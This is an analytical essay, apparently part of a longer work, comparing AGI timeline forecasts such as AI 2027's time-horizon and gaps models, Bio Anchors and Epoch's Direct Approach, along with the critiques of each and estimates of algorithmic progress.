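Steve Newman, a software engineer, gives a reason to expect errors in the other direction. His essay *The AI Progress Paradox*, on the blog Second Thoughts, argues that people discover the full size of some problems only by solving parts of them. Self-driving cars did well in an American government contest in 2007, yet sixteen years later, after millions of driverless miles, Newman still didn't consider them ready for general use. The cars had to stay in their lanes before they could encounter windblown trash, and they had to cope with trash before they could drive enough miles to encounter fire crews. Nobody he knew of had foreseen that people would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

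Research on cancer went the same way. Drugs that worked for one patient failed for another, and researchers learned that cancer was many diseases.

Suppose a field has completed 10 of an apparent 100 units of research and completes 10 more every decade. The remaining 90 units seem to need nine decades. If each decade's work also uncovers 8 new units, the remaining work shrinks by only 2 units a decade and takes 45 decades to finish. Forecasters could correct for this if they knew how fast new work would turn up, but that rate also depends on the part of the problem they haven't seen.

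Newman's examples also include tasks that required less than people expected. Early researchers assumed that a chess program would have to master thinking, and it didn't. GPT-4 did very well on an advanced school biology exam, which he attributed to shallow reasoning and an enormous store of knowledge. He takes such cases as proof that the tests were poor measures of general intelligence, and so that AGI is further away than it seemed. But they also mean that a forecaster who chooses a particular task as a milestone can see it reached early.

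In 2023 Newman expected AGI to take decades, partly because language models were succeeding only at tasks that a qualified person could do in a few minutes without revising anything. Models had passed that limit by 2025, when GPT-5 had a time horizon of over two hours. His general point about hidden work still holds, but he was wrong to use this limit to judge how long the remaining work would take.

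### Extending a trend to the superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to be more explicit in *Timelines Forecast*, part of the *AI 2027* project. They estimated when the leading AI company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best engineer but 30 times faster. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human research engineer on 5% of its computing budget.

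Their simpler method extends the trend in time horizons:

1. They start from 15 minutes, the longest tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed with 80% reliability in METR's tests.
2. They choose the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Eli Lifland chose ten years of human work and Nikola Jurkovic six weeks.
3. They estimate that the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, and give probabilities to later doublings taking the same time, less time or more.
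4. They add about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one because companies have better models than the ones they release.
5. They shorten the result to allow for AI that speeds up AI research.

The third step does most of the work. Let *n* be the number of doublings needed, *T*₀ the time that the first one takes, and *d* the ratio between the time for each doubling and the time for the one before. Then

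$$\text{wait} = T_0\,(1 + d + d^2 + \dots + d^{\,n-1}) = T_0\,\frac{1-d^{\,n}}{1-d}$$

If doublings take constant time, *d* is 1 and the wait is *n* times *T*₀. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, *d* is 0.9. Lifland gave this accelerating case a probability of 45%, and Jurkovic gave it 40%. The table shows the wait under each assumption, before the adjustments in steps 4 and 5. A working year is 2,000 hours.

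| Required time horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Wait at a constant 4.5 months | Wait if each doubling is 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Unlimited | infinite | never | 45 months |

The two forecasters' estimates of the requirement differ by a factor of 80. That difference changes the wait by more than two years if doublings take constant time, but by less than eight months if they accelerate. Both forecasters got a median of 2027 from this method.

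In June 2025, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, a long attack on the model that centres on the last row. titotal pointed out that the accelerating curve reaches infinity after *T*₀/(1 − *d*), whatever the starting horizon or the requirement. The date therefore depends almost entirely on the first doubling time and the 10%. A Reddit user had set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave a median of 2035. titotal complained that the forecasters had neither explained the 10% nor given it any uncertainty.

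AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon must also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. This answers the nanosecond example, because if each earlier doubling took longer in the same proportion, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

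The reply also gives two arguments for the acceleration itself. The first is that an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has, by definition, an unlimited time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. The second is that doubling a one-minute horizon mostly takes specialist knowledge, whereas doubling a thousand-year horizon mostly takes planning and noticing mistakes. Those skills carry over from one long task to another, so later doublings should be easier.

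titotal had doubted this, since language models learn from examples and the world holds far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. The argument from unlimited horizons has a different weakness. It shows that growth must eventually outrun an exponential if such an AI ever exists, but the change could come long after six weeks or even ten years. Lifland expects it to show earlier and admits that he is unsure.

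He also tested his intuitions by judging how hard various doublings were before calculating the *d* his answers implied. Comparing hours with weeks gave 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave 0.7. With his ten-year requirement, 0.93 means a wait of about 45 months and 0.7 means 15 months. The team used 0.92 as the median in its later model, partly because 0.7 fitted past data badly. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, notes that changing *d* alone can move the later model's date for an Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data on *d*.

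The 15 minutes is the only one of the other inputs that was measured. The forecasters chose a doubling time of 4.5 months after weighing three estimates. METR's data gave 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months from 2024 on, and another coding benchmark gave 2.5 months. Lifland set the required horizon by judgement. His estimate for real work at an AI company was about six months, which he raised to ten years because METR's tasks are easier than real work of the same length. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

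Like Hanson's percentages, a trend in time horizons depends on growing inputs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* combined its model with OpenAI's projections of its spending on computation up to 2030. In the paper's illustrative scenario, slower growth in computation delays the arrival of AI with a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033.

### Adding up the gaps

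Lifland put more weight on a second method, called benchmarks and gaps. It first forecasts when AI will match the best human on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. It then lists what such an AI would still lack and estimates how many months it would take to close each gap at the 2024 pace of progress. The table gives the forecasters' medians, with a third column from professional forecasters at the firm FutureSearch.

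| What the AI must still learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 | Doubling time and required horizon |
| Work in large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 | Trend in lines of code, then adjusted by judgement |
| Work without ready-made tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 | Partial data and guesswork |
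| Run several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 | Judgement that earlier gaps mostly cover it |
| Learn the specialities of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 | Judgement that extra training is quick |
| Become 30 times faster and more numerous | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 | Past falls in the price of AI |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 | Allowance for the unknown |

The columns add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch's forecasters. (The median of the total would be somewhat higher than the sum of the medians, because the estimates have long upper tails.) FutureSearch's forecasters used the same list and evidence as the other two, but their total was around twice as long. Their median date for the superhuman coder was 2032, against Lifland's 2028 and Jurkovic's 2027.

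The third gap shows how a numerical estimate can be derived from little data. RE-Bench lets an AI check its score at any time, which real work doesn't. Jurkovic estimated that one advantage of this kind, being able to make many attempts and keep the best, was worth four to eight months of progress and represented about a third of the gap. The full gap would then be 12 to 24 months, but he expected earlier advances to have closed half of it, leaving 6 to 12 months. He also estimated how far AI performance on messy tasks lagged behind performance on tidy ones, and found a lag of 15 months for short tasks and 7 months for long ones.

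Yet his median was 3 months. He had widened his interval to 0.5–18 months, partly because training on easily checked tasks might carry over well to others. The model uses the geometric mean of the two ends as the median, so lowering the bottom end also lowered the median. He described the figure as mostly an intuitive guess.

titotal objected that the gaps are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can validate them. The RE-Bench stage came in for harsher criticism. The forecasters had fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and assumed a ceiling of about 2.0. They found that AI would reach their threshold of 1.5 in 2026, and reported that changing the ceiling made little difference. But they had tried only ceilings well above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the threshold, and when titotal let the data set the ceiling, the curve had almost flattened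 already.

The simulation did not use the fitted curve. Each forecaster had instead entered a range of dates by hand, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The AI Futures Project replied that the curve had informed these ranges and that adjusting a trend by judgement is reasonable. It largely agreed that the RE-Bench stage served no purpose, attributed this to a lack of time, and dropped the stage from the next model.

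The method passes the test for circularity described earlier, because a month of progress at the 2024 pace is a unit of fixed size. When titotal ran Lifland's version without a speed-up from AI, the median forecast moved four years later. But nobody can observe how many months of progress at the 2024 pace a gap such as "anything else" contains.

Corrections also moved the dates. titotal ran the simpler model backwards and found that it implied a much larger speed-up from AI since 2022 than Jurkovic believed. The cause was a bug that, halfway to the superhuman coder, could make AI's speed-up of research 3.06-fold instead of the 1.87-fold Lifland had intended. Fixing it made the median nine months later. Together with changes suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, the repairs moved Lifland's median in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder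 by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

In April 2025 Lifland had also published a personal forecast, with a median of 2030, that allowed for factors outside both models. The corrected model therefore ended up near his existing forecast. Outsiders found most of the problems, and Lifland had published his own date separately before anyone fixed them, which counts against the suspicion that the model was tuned to match it. Readers could see from the start that his own date differed from his model's by two or three years.

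### Human-only research-years

In a companion forecast, *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long it would take to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human at the whole job of AI research, including choosing which experiments to run. They measured this time in human-only research-years, meaning years of work by people without help from AI, and assumed a fixed supply of hardware. Their estimate combines four possibilities.

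| What the step requires | Probability | Human-only years (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing, because the first superhuman coder can already do it | 15% | 0 |
| New training tasks that need no more computation than the coder's | 25% | 2 (1 to 4) |
| New training tasks that need much more computation | 30% | about 5 (2 to 15) |
| A scientific advance, such as learning from less data | 30% | about 5 (2 to 15) |

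They simplified this to a 15% chance of zero years. Otherwise, the median is 4 years, with an 80% interval from 1.5 to 10 years. Including the 15% chance of zero, the overall median is about 3.4 years.

The probabilities and durations do not come from a dataset. The argument for the 15% is that people have been poor at guessing which skills will be hard for machines. The estimate for the scientific advance rests on the argument that similar barriers took years, not decades, to overcome, with the progress of game-playing AI as the example. Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for diminishing returns only through their intuitions about the totals.

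The forecast converts research-years into calendar time by dividing them by the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. The forecast puts the multiplier at 5 once the superhuman coder exists. If it stays at 5, four years of research take 0.8 years (a little under ten months), and the interval of 1.5 to 10 years becomes about four months to two years. In the forecast's simulation, the multiplier instead rises to 25 as the superhuman researcher gets closer, and the median is 0.3 years. FutureSearch's forecasters gave 0.55 years.

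Kokotajlo and Lifland derived the factor of 5 from several guessed effects. For example, they thought fast coding would let a company concentrate its computing power on the best project, speeding up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Smaller experiments, less wasted computation and more elaborate experiments would each add to the speedup, but a workforce of identical copies might share the same blind spots. The combined estimate was 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10, which they rounded down to 5 after considering what they might have missed. They called the result just a guess. Within that interval alone, four research-years could take from 5 to 14 months.

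The same procedure gave a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected this because it felt too high, and used 25 after two other calculations gave 26 and 24. Those calculations used answers from a poll of six safety researchers, a larger poll on Twitter, eight friends who work or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Both also used the same estimate of how much a company gains if all its researchers are as good as its best, so they are not fully independent. If 417 was wrong, the earlier figure of 5 is also doubtful, because it came from the same kind of breakdown. Kokotajlo and Lifland list this among the limitations of their estimate.

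Human-only research-years have a clearer meaning than percentages, but they are hard to check. Once a company has a superhuman coder, it is unlikely to stop using it for several years to measure how fast its staff would work alone. Outsiders will be able to observe the calendar time, which is the number of research-years divided by the speed multiplier. Four research-years at a multiplier of 5 take as long as eight at a multiplier of 10, so an accurate forecast of the date wouldn't show that the estimate of either number was right.

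The estimates become less certain for later steps in the forecast. The step from the superhuman researcher to one vastly better than any human has a median of 19 human-only years and an 80% interval from 2.3 to 380. The last step, to an AI far better than the best human at every cognitive task, has a median of 95 years and an interval from 2.4 years to a million, which is so wide that it gives almost no information about how much research remains. Multipliers of 250 and more reduce the median to about two months of calendar time.

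### Many curves through the same points

titotal's broadest criticism was that METR's data can't choose between very different futures. Two curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted the 11 data points almost equally well, yet one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030 while the other reached a few months. titotal then drew six curves, endorsing none of them, and noted when each would meet the two forecasters' requirements.

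| Assumption about time horizons | Reach six weeks (Jurkovic) | Reach ten years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Recent pace, with each doubling 20% quicker | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve with Jurkovic's inputs | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Recent pace continues unchanged | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
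| Growth levels off at about ten hours | never | never |

The AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique and said it would have fit in on the project's own blog. New measurements can at least shorten the list. The tenfold yearly growth mentioned earlier means a doubling every 3.6 months, which counts against METR's long-run trend of doubling every seven months. But it doesn't show whether the pace is fast and steady or accelerating, and under Lifland's requirement those two cases give dates up to three years apart.

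The AI Futures Project and titotal still disagreed about how to use such a model. titotal wanted strong theoretical reasons or a good match with existing data before anyone based decisions on it, and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project answered that people can't avoid making assumptions about when AGI will arrive. Someone deciding whether to go to law school makes one, even if they refuse to name a date. The team argued that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". In December 2025 it added a notice to both forecasts that they rely substantially on intuitive judgement.

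In a 2026 update to its newer model, the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimate of four months per doubling, that change brings the date forward by about half a year. If Newman is right that each advance uncovers more work, we would expect the requirement to rise instead. Kokotajlo may have learned that AI with a shorter horizon is more useful than he had thought, which would be evidence about the requirement. He may also have felt that the milestone was close and lowered the requirement to match.

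## Setting the requirement by computing power

The people who supply percentages and research-years follow AI closely, and most of them probably have some idea of when AGI will arrive. In Bio Anchors, Cotra looked for a requirement outside the field. Neuroscientists count synapses, and biologists estimate how long animals have existed, for reasons unrelated to AI timelines. According to Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, Cotra wanted to use such figures to estimate when somebody will be able to afford to train an AI model as big as a human brain, by fairly crude trial and error, on the hardest tasks humans do.

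### From a brain to a training run

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a summary that Scott Alexander wrote in 2022, gives the main calculation in round numbers:

1. A human brain has about 10^15 synapses. Each fires about once a second, and each firing does roughly the work of one arithmetic operation, so the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. Joe Carlsmith, who studied the question for Open Philanthropy, put the range at 10^13 to 10^17.
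2. Cotra looked at how human inventions compare with their natural counterparts and assumed that an AI would be ten times less efficient than a brain. That raises the figure to 10^16.
3. If each parameter (an adjustable number inside a neural network) accounts for about ten operations a second, the network has about 10^15 parameters. GPT-3 had about 10^11.
4. Past machine learning projects show how training computation grows with the size of the network. Extending that trend to 10^15 parameters gives 10^30 operations or more.

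How much more depends on the task length, meaning how long the AI has to work before it finds out how well it did. A gambler at a slot machine finds out in a second, while the founder of a company may wait ten years. Cotra didn't know what task length AGI would need, so she used three, of roughly minutes, hours and years. Each step up multiplies the computation by a thousand. (METR's time horizon is a different quantity, which describes the tasks that a finished model can complete.)

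She added three anchors that don't use this calculation in the same way. The table lists them all with the weights she gave them.

| Anchor | Source of the figure | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^15 operations a second for the 10^9 seconds of childhood and adolescence | 10^24 | 5% |
| Neural network, short tasks | Brain-sized network, minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
| Neural network, medium tasks | Brain-sized network, hours | 10^33 | 30% |
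| Neural network, long tasks | Brain-sized network, years | 10^36 | 15% |
| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the genome has, about 7.5 × 10^8, and long tasks | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | 10^20 animals at 10^5 operations a second for 10^16 seconds | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Epoch AI explains that Cotra left the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

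The evolution figure is calculated as if all animals were nematode worms, because other animals hardly change the total. The genome anchor is based on the idea that researchers might copy evolution by searching for a short set of instructions that grows into a large brain. Alexander found the genome anchor especially odd because a Japanese plant has a genome fifty times larger than ours.

### From operations to a date

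In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 operations, so a training run of 10^33 operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, many times the world's wealth. Cotra expected three trends to make such a run affordable. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to about 1% of GDP.

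Suppose both halving times are 2.5 years. By 2025, $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26 operations and the requirement has fallen to 2.5 × 10^32, which leaves a gap of 5.8 orders of magnitude. From then on the gap shrinks each year by a factor of

$$2^{1/2.5}\times 2^{1/2.5}\times 2^{1/2} = 2^{1.3} \approx 2.46$$

or 0.39 orders of magnitude. It closes after 14.8 years, around 2040, when the training run costs about $170 billion. Once spending reaches the ceiling it can grow only as fast as the economy, and each further factor of ten takes about four years instead of 2.6. Cotra's full model puts wide ranges around the anchors and comes out later than this sketch, with a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

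Alexander noticed that four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, although the requirements span 17 orders of magnitude. Metaculus had a median of 2052 at the time, and a survey of 352 AI experts had given 2062. The agreement among the anchors is weaker evidence than agreement among independent methods would be, because all six use the same forecasts of spending, prices and algorithms, and exponential growth reduces huge differences in the requirement to a few decades. The Metaculus forecasters may also have read Cotra's report, though the surveyed experts answered before it existed.

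Alexander also tried his own inputs. He raised the weight on the lifetime anchor from 5% to 20%, dropped the long-task network, cut the spending ceiling by 90%, and assumed faster algorithmic progress but slower falls in price. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This small shift is weaker evidence that the forecast is robust than it seems, because some of his changes brought the date forward and others pushed it back.

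### How independent the requirement is

The estimate of the brain's computation passes the test for circularity. If effective compute turns out to grow twice as fast as Cotra thought, that is no reason to believe the brain has more synapses, so the forecast has to move earlier. This is an advantage over asking an expert for a percentage.

However, Cotra made several choices in getting from synapses to a computing requirement that biology doesn't settle. The largest is the length of the tasks the AI trains on. An AI could learn to write books from short tasks if a good book is mostly a string of good sentences, but the tasks are long if it has to finish a whole book before anyone can tell whether it is good. Karnofsky reports that technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis, and that some thought all the important tasks would be among those that need the least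 computing power. At the rates in the example above, moving from one task length to the next changes the date by nearly eight years.

The weights are also Cotra's judgement, though there is good evidence for the low weight on the lifetime anchor. Training GPT-3 took 10^23 operations, only a tenth of that anchor. Alexander points out that if 10^24 were enough, some company would soon have built human-level AI by accident. In 2020 there was no comparable evidence for choosing between 10^30 and 10^36.

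How to combine the anchors is also open to argument. A commenter on *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* observed that if an AI has to meet all the conditions, the forecaster should take the latest date. If the anchors are alternative routes to AGI, the one that needs the least computing power sets the date. Cotra instead treated them as rival hypotheses and averaged their probabilities. The same discussion also considers treating the anchors as separate measurements of one quantity and giving the more precise ones more weight. For two anchors at 10^30 and 10^36, each with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, averaging their probabilities gives a centre of 10^33 and a standard deviation of 4.2 orders. Treating them as independent measurements gives the same centre but a standard deviation of 2.1 orders.

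The weights on the anchors may matter less than their number suggests. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and a forecaster who keeps only the brain-sized network with tasks that take hours to days gets almost the same dates. That forecast depends on a biological figure multiplied by a guess about task length.

When Cotra released the report in 2020, she described her estimates in *Draft report on AI timelines* as "very much in flux". One enthusiastic reader compared the framework to a climate model and argued that it assumes very little. Somebody who thinks that data will be the bottleneck, for example, can raise the requirement and replace the trend in algorithms with a trend in data collection. But because the framework can express nearly every view, support for any one of them has to come from the inputs.

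The last judgement is that AGI will follow once the computing power is affordable. A company also has to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to let the AI practise the key tasks an enormous number of times, which Karnofsky concedes may be prohibitively difficult. Cotra wrote that her model estimates when the computation will be attainable, not directly when transformative AI will arrive. She expected it to overstate the chance of transformative AI by 2025, because data, testing or regulation could cause delays, and to understate the chance by 2075, because somebody would probably have found another route by then.

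### Bounding or pinpointing

Yudkowsky objects that the anchors measure the wrong thing. Evolution produced the human brain by blind search, and he sees no reason to infer from the computing power it used how much people would need when they partly understand what they are building. In his 2021 dialogue, he recalls that in about 2006 he rejected an estimate based on evolution. As he saw it, evolutionary search required an extreme amount of computing power to build AI, and it appealed to its supporters mainly because they didn't need to know how to design a mind. He also rejects the neural network anchors, because the first AGI may not have a parameter count or a training phase of the kind that Cotra describes.

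Alexander illustrated the worry with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict when space travel will arrive. The scientist notices that the moon travels through space, measures its size, and concludes that ships will do the same once they are as large as the moon. This requirement doesn't depend on any prior belief about the date of space travel, but it is still irrelevant to forecasting that date.

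Karnofsky's answer in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* is that the report doesn't need to know the route, because it bounds the date and does not pinpoint it. If the method that Cotra highlights would work, and somebody would use it or a cheaper one once they could afford it, then

$$P(\text{AGI by year } y) \;\ge\; P(\text{the method works and is affordable by } y)$$

Suppose the method, if it works, has a 50% chance of being affordable by 2052. Someone who is 80% confident in the method should then give AGI by 2052 at least a 40% chance, and someone who is 20% confident should give it at least 10%. These figures are minimums, so they don't rule out AGI arriving much sooner. Karnofsky accepts this, and says that Bio Anchors offers no argument against expecting AGI early for unrelated reasons.

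Yudkowsky would choose a low figure for the method. He suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up to Cotra's brain-sized network, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky didn't think the exact design would succeed either, but he thought something fairly close to it probably would, given decades of further innovation. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that by 2026 no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky seemed to expect had appeared, and that progress had stayed smooth. Models have gone far beyond GPT-3, which favours Karnofsky's looser claim. But their progress is a poor test of Yudkowsky's claim about the exact design, because companies now add a great deal of reinforcement learning and better data to the original recipe.

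Jennifer Lin (2022), in *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, challenges the bound more directly. She gives reasons to doubt that the architectures of 2022 would reach AGI at any scale. A defender could respond that evolution produced general intelligence and propose repeating its search with 10^41 operations. But researchers would have to choose a set of designs to search, which evolution didn't have to do, and Lin argues that we don't know how to specify one that both contains a design capable of AGI and can be searched efficiently by a computer.

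Lin's objection matters because the evolution anchor is supposed to be the safest. Cotra's figure of 10^41 operations counts only activity in animals' nervous systems, and leaves out the physical world in which those animals lived and competed. Researchers who wanted to repeat the search would have to build a substitute for that world. They might find one that needs little computing power, and they would have many shortcuts that evolution lacked, but the figure doesn't include the knowledge of how to build such a substitute or use those shortcuts. A sceptic can therefore accept every biological estimate and still reject the bound.

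### Reusing the requirement

Tom Davidson's 2023 model keeps Cotra's structure but changes how its inputs grow. The requirement for AGI is still a probability distribution over the training computation needed with 2020 algorithms, including some probability that no amount would be enough. Davidson's median was 10^36 operations. He added a lower milestone, an AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. His best guess was that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as that, which puts the milestone at about 10^32.

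Cotra assumed that prices and algorithms improve at steady rates. In Davidson's model, the rates depend on how much companies spend on research, and AI takes over part of that research before AGI exists. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that these changes moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. They don't support the requirement itself, which Davidson treats as the most subjective factor in the framework. The requirement affects the pace of progress as well as the date of AGI. When Davidson lowered the median requirement to about 10^31, the chance of getting from the 20% milestone to AGI within three years rose from about 50% to 70%.

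### Replacing biology with scaling laws

Epoch AI's Direct Approach gets its requirement from measurements of AI models. Researchers at DeepMind had found that a language model's loss *L* depends on its number of parameters *N* and on the amount of text *D* it trains on, counted in tokens (short pieces of words):

$$L = E + \frac{306}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}}$$

*E* is the loss of a perfect predictor, so *L* − *E* measures how far the model's text differs from human text. A judge trying to tell the two apart gains that much evidence per token on average, so the judge has to read more as the difference shrinks. Epoch AI assumes that AI will be transformative when its scientific writing can pass for an expert's over roughly the length of a scientific paper.

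Let *k* be the number of tokens a human judge reads before reaching a verdict, *s* the factor by which people are slower than an ideal judge, and *c* the evidence required, which is about 2.2 for 90% confidence starting from even odds. The model then has to achieve

$$L - E \approx \frac{s\,c}{k}$$

Epoch AI's range for *k* is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a midpoint of about 21,000 on a logarithmic scale, and its median for *s* is 53. With that midpoint and median, *L* − *E* has to fall to about 0.0055. The combination of *N* and *D* that achieves this with the least computation takes about 10^34 operations.

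The scaling law was measured, but Epoch AI set both *k* and *s* with the help of an internal poll, and calls these inputs "illustrative and highly speculative guesses". The computation rises with roughly the 6.5th power of *k*/*s*, so a tenfold error in either number moves the requirement by 6.5 orders of magnitude. The range for *k* alone moves it by 13 orders, and the range for *s* from its 15th to its 85th percentile, 9.84 to 290, moves it by almost ten. The people polled work on AI forecasting, and an outsider can't tell whether their own timelines influenced their answers.

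Epoch AI also reduces the probability of requirements near 10^25 operations, because companies had trained models of that size without producing transformative AI. It then moves every estimate two sevenths of the way towards 10^25 on the logarithmic scale, because it views the method as giving an upper bound: good reasoning might be automated with less computation. An estimate of 10^34 becomes about 3 × 10^31, a reduction of more than 300-fold. The fraction is a judgement about how loose the bound is, and Epoch AI introduced this second adjustment after publishing the first version of the model.

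The model's default inputs gave a median of 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. Epoch AI warned that these dates were not its overall view.

Loss may also be the wrong measure. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but also a lower score, 137 against 149. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference. If companies can raise capability without lowering the loss, AGI may need far less computation than a perfect imitation of scientific writing would require.

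### The weak input

The blogger nostalgebraist thought that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two weak inputs. In the critique that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes, nostalgebraist called the whole model a wrapper for the assumption that computation will keep getting cheaper. If that continues long enough, companies will be able to afford even a simulation of evolution. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that Cotra's model was still useful for calculating when the computation would be affordable.

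Nostalgebraist's secondary complaint was about algorithmic progress. Cotra admitted that she had done "very little research" into it and had spent less time on it than on any other main component. Her main source, a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, compared six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019. The computation needed to match the oldest had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years because she expected slower progress on a transformative task than on a narrow test that many researchers could aim at directly, though she noted that others might reasonably shorten it. Nostalgebraist concluded "that she spent time on the wrong things", and her estimate of algorithmic progress later caused most of the model's error.

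Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research made the related criticism that Cotra had used single fixed values for how fast prices fell and algorithms improved, so the spread of her forecast left out her uncertainty about those rates. She had put much more effort into showing the uncertainty about the requirement than the uncertainty about how fast researchers would lower it.

### How fast algorithms improve now

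Later measurements are much higher than Cotra's figure. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines many benchmarks into a single capability scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. It then uses training computation data to distinguish the gains due to larger training runs from the gains at fixed computation. If capability rises by *a* points for each tenfold increase in computation and by *b* points a year with computation held fixed, efficiency improves by *b*/*a* orders of magnitude a year. The paper estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, or 0.78 orders of magnitude.

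Other methods give very different rates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least computation, and finds efficiency gains of 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. A commenter objected that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which are widely thought to have been trained with a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could match these two with much less computation without being much more efficient than the best models of the earlier date.

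At the other extreme is *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, in which Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient in six years, or about 1.9 times as efficient each year.

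| What the estimate compares | Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to lower a requirement 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption for a transformative task | 1.3 to 1.4 | 20 to 30 |
| Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 13 |
| Small language models, pretraining only, 2019–2025 | 1.9 | 11 |
| Language models, pretraining only, 2012–2023 | 3 | 6.3 |
| Frontier models on many benchmarks | 6 | 3.9 |
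| Cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 1.7 to 2.5 |

Part of the disagreement comes from scale. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations per model, too few to show the full benefit of methods that, like the transformer, help more in large training runs. Some gains also happen only once. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes how researchers misjudged the best balance between model size and the amount of training data until 2022. Correcting this mistake improved efficiency.

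Information from inside Anthropic suggests that outsiders may have underestimated the gains. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes post-training. A commenter there pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

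Anyone who overestimates a model's training computation will underestimate algorithmic progress. Suppose that matching a 2026 model with the methods of 2023 would have taken 10^29 operations. If outsiders think the 2026 model's training took 3 × 10^26 operations, they will conclude that efficiency rose 333-fold in three years, or 6.9-fold a year. If it actually took 10^26, efficiency rose 1,000-fold, or tenfold a year.

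### Remaining research returns

Cotra's requirement of 10^33 operations is the computation that AGI would need with the methods of 2020. If that requirement halved every 2.5 years, as she assumes, six years of progress would lower it to about 10^32.3 by the end of 2026. If it fell sixfold a year instead, it would reach 10^28.3. A training run of 10^26 operations would fall short by 6.3 orders of magnitude in the first case and 2.3 in the second. Two forecasters who agree about the brain, the task length and the price of chips can therefore still disagree about the remaining gap by a factor of nearly ten thousand.

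Nobody has measured how much recent research lowered the requirement for AGI. The estimates show how much less computing power it now takes to reach levels of ability that earlier models already had. A forecaster who subtracts 4.7 orders of magnitude from Cotra's figure assumes that the same discoveries help just as much with abilities that today's models lack. Benson-Tilsen would dispute this, since he thinks the missing ideas are of a different kind.

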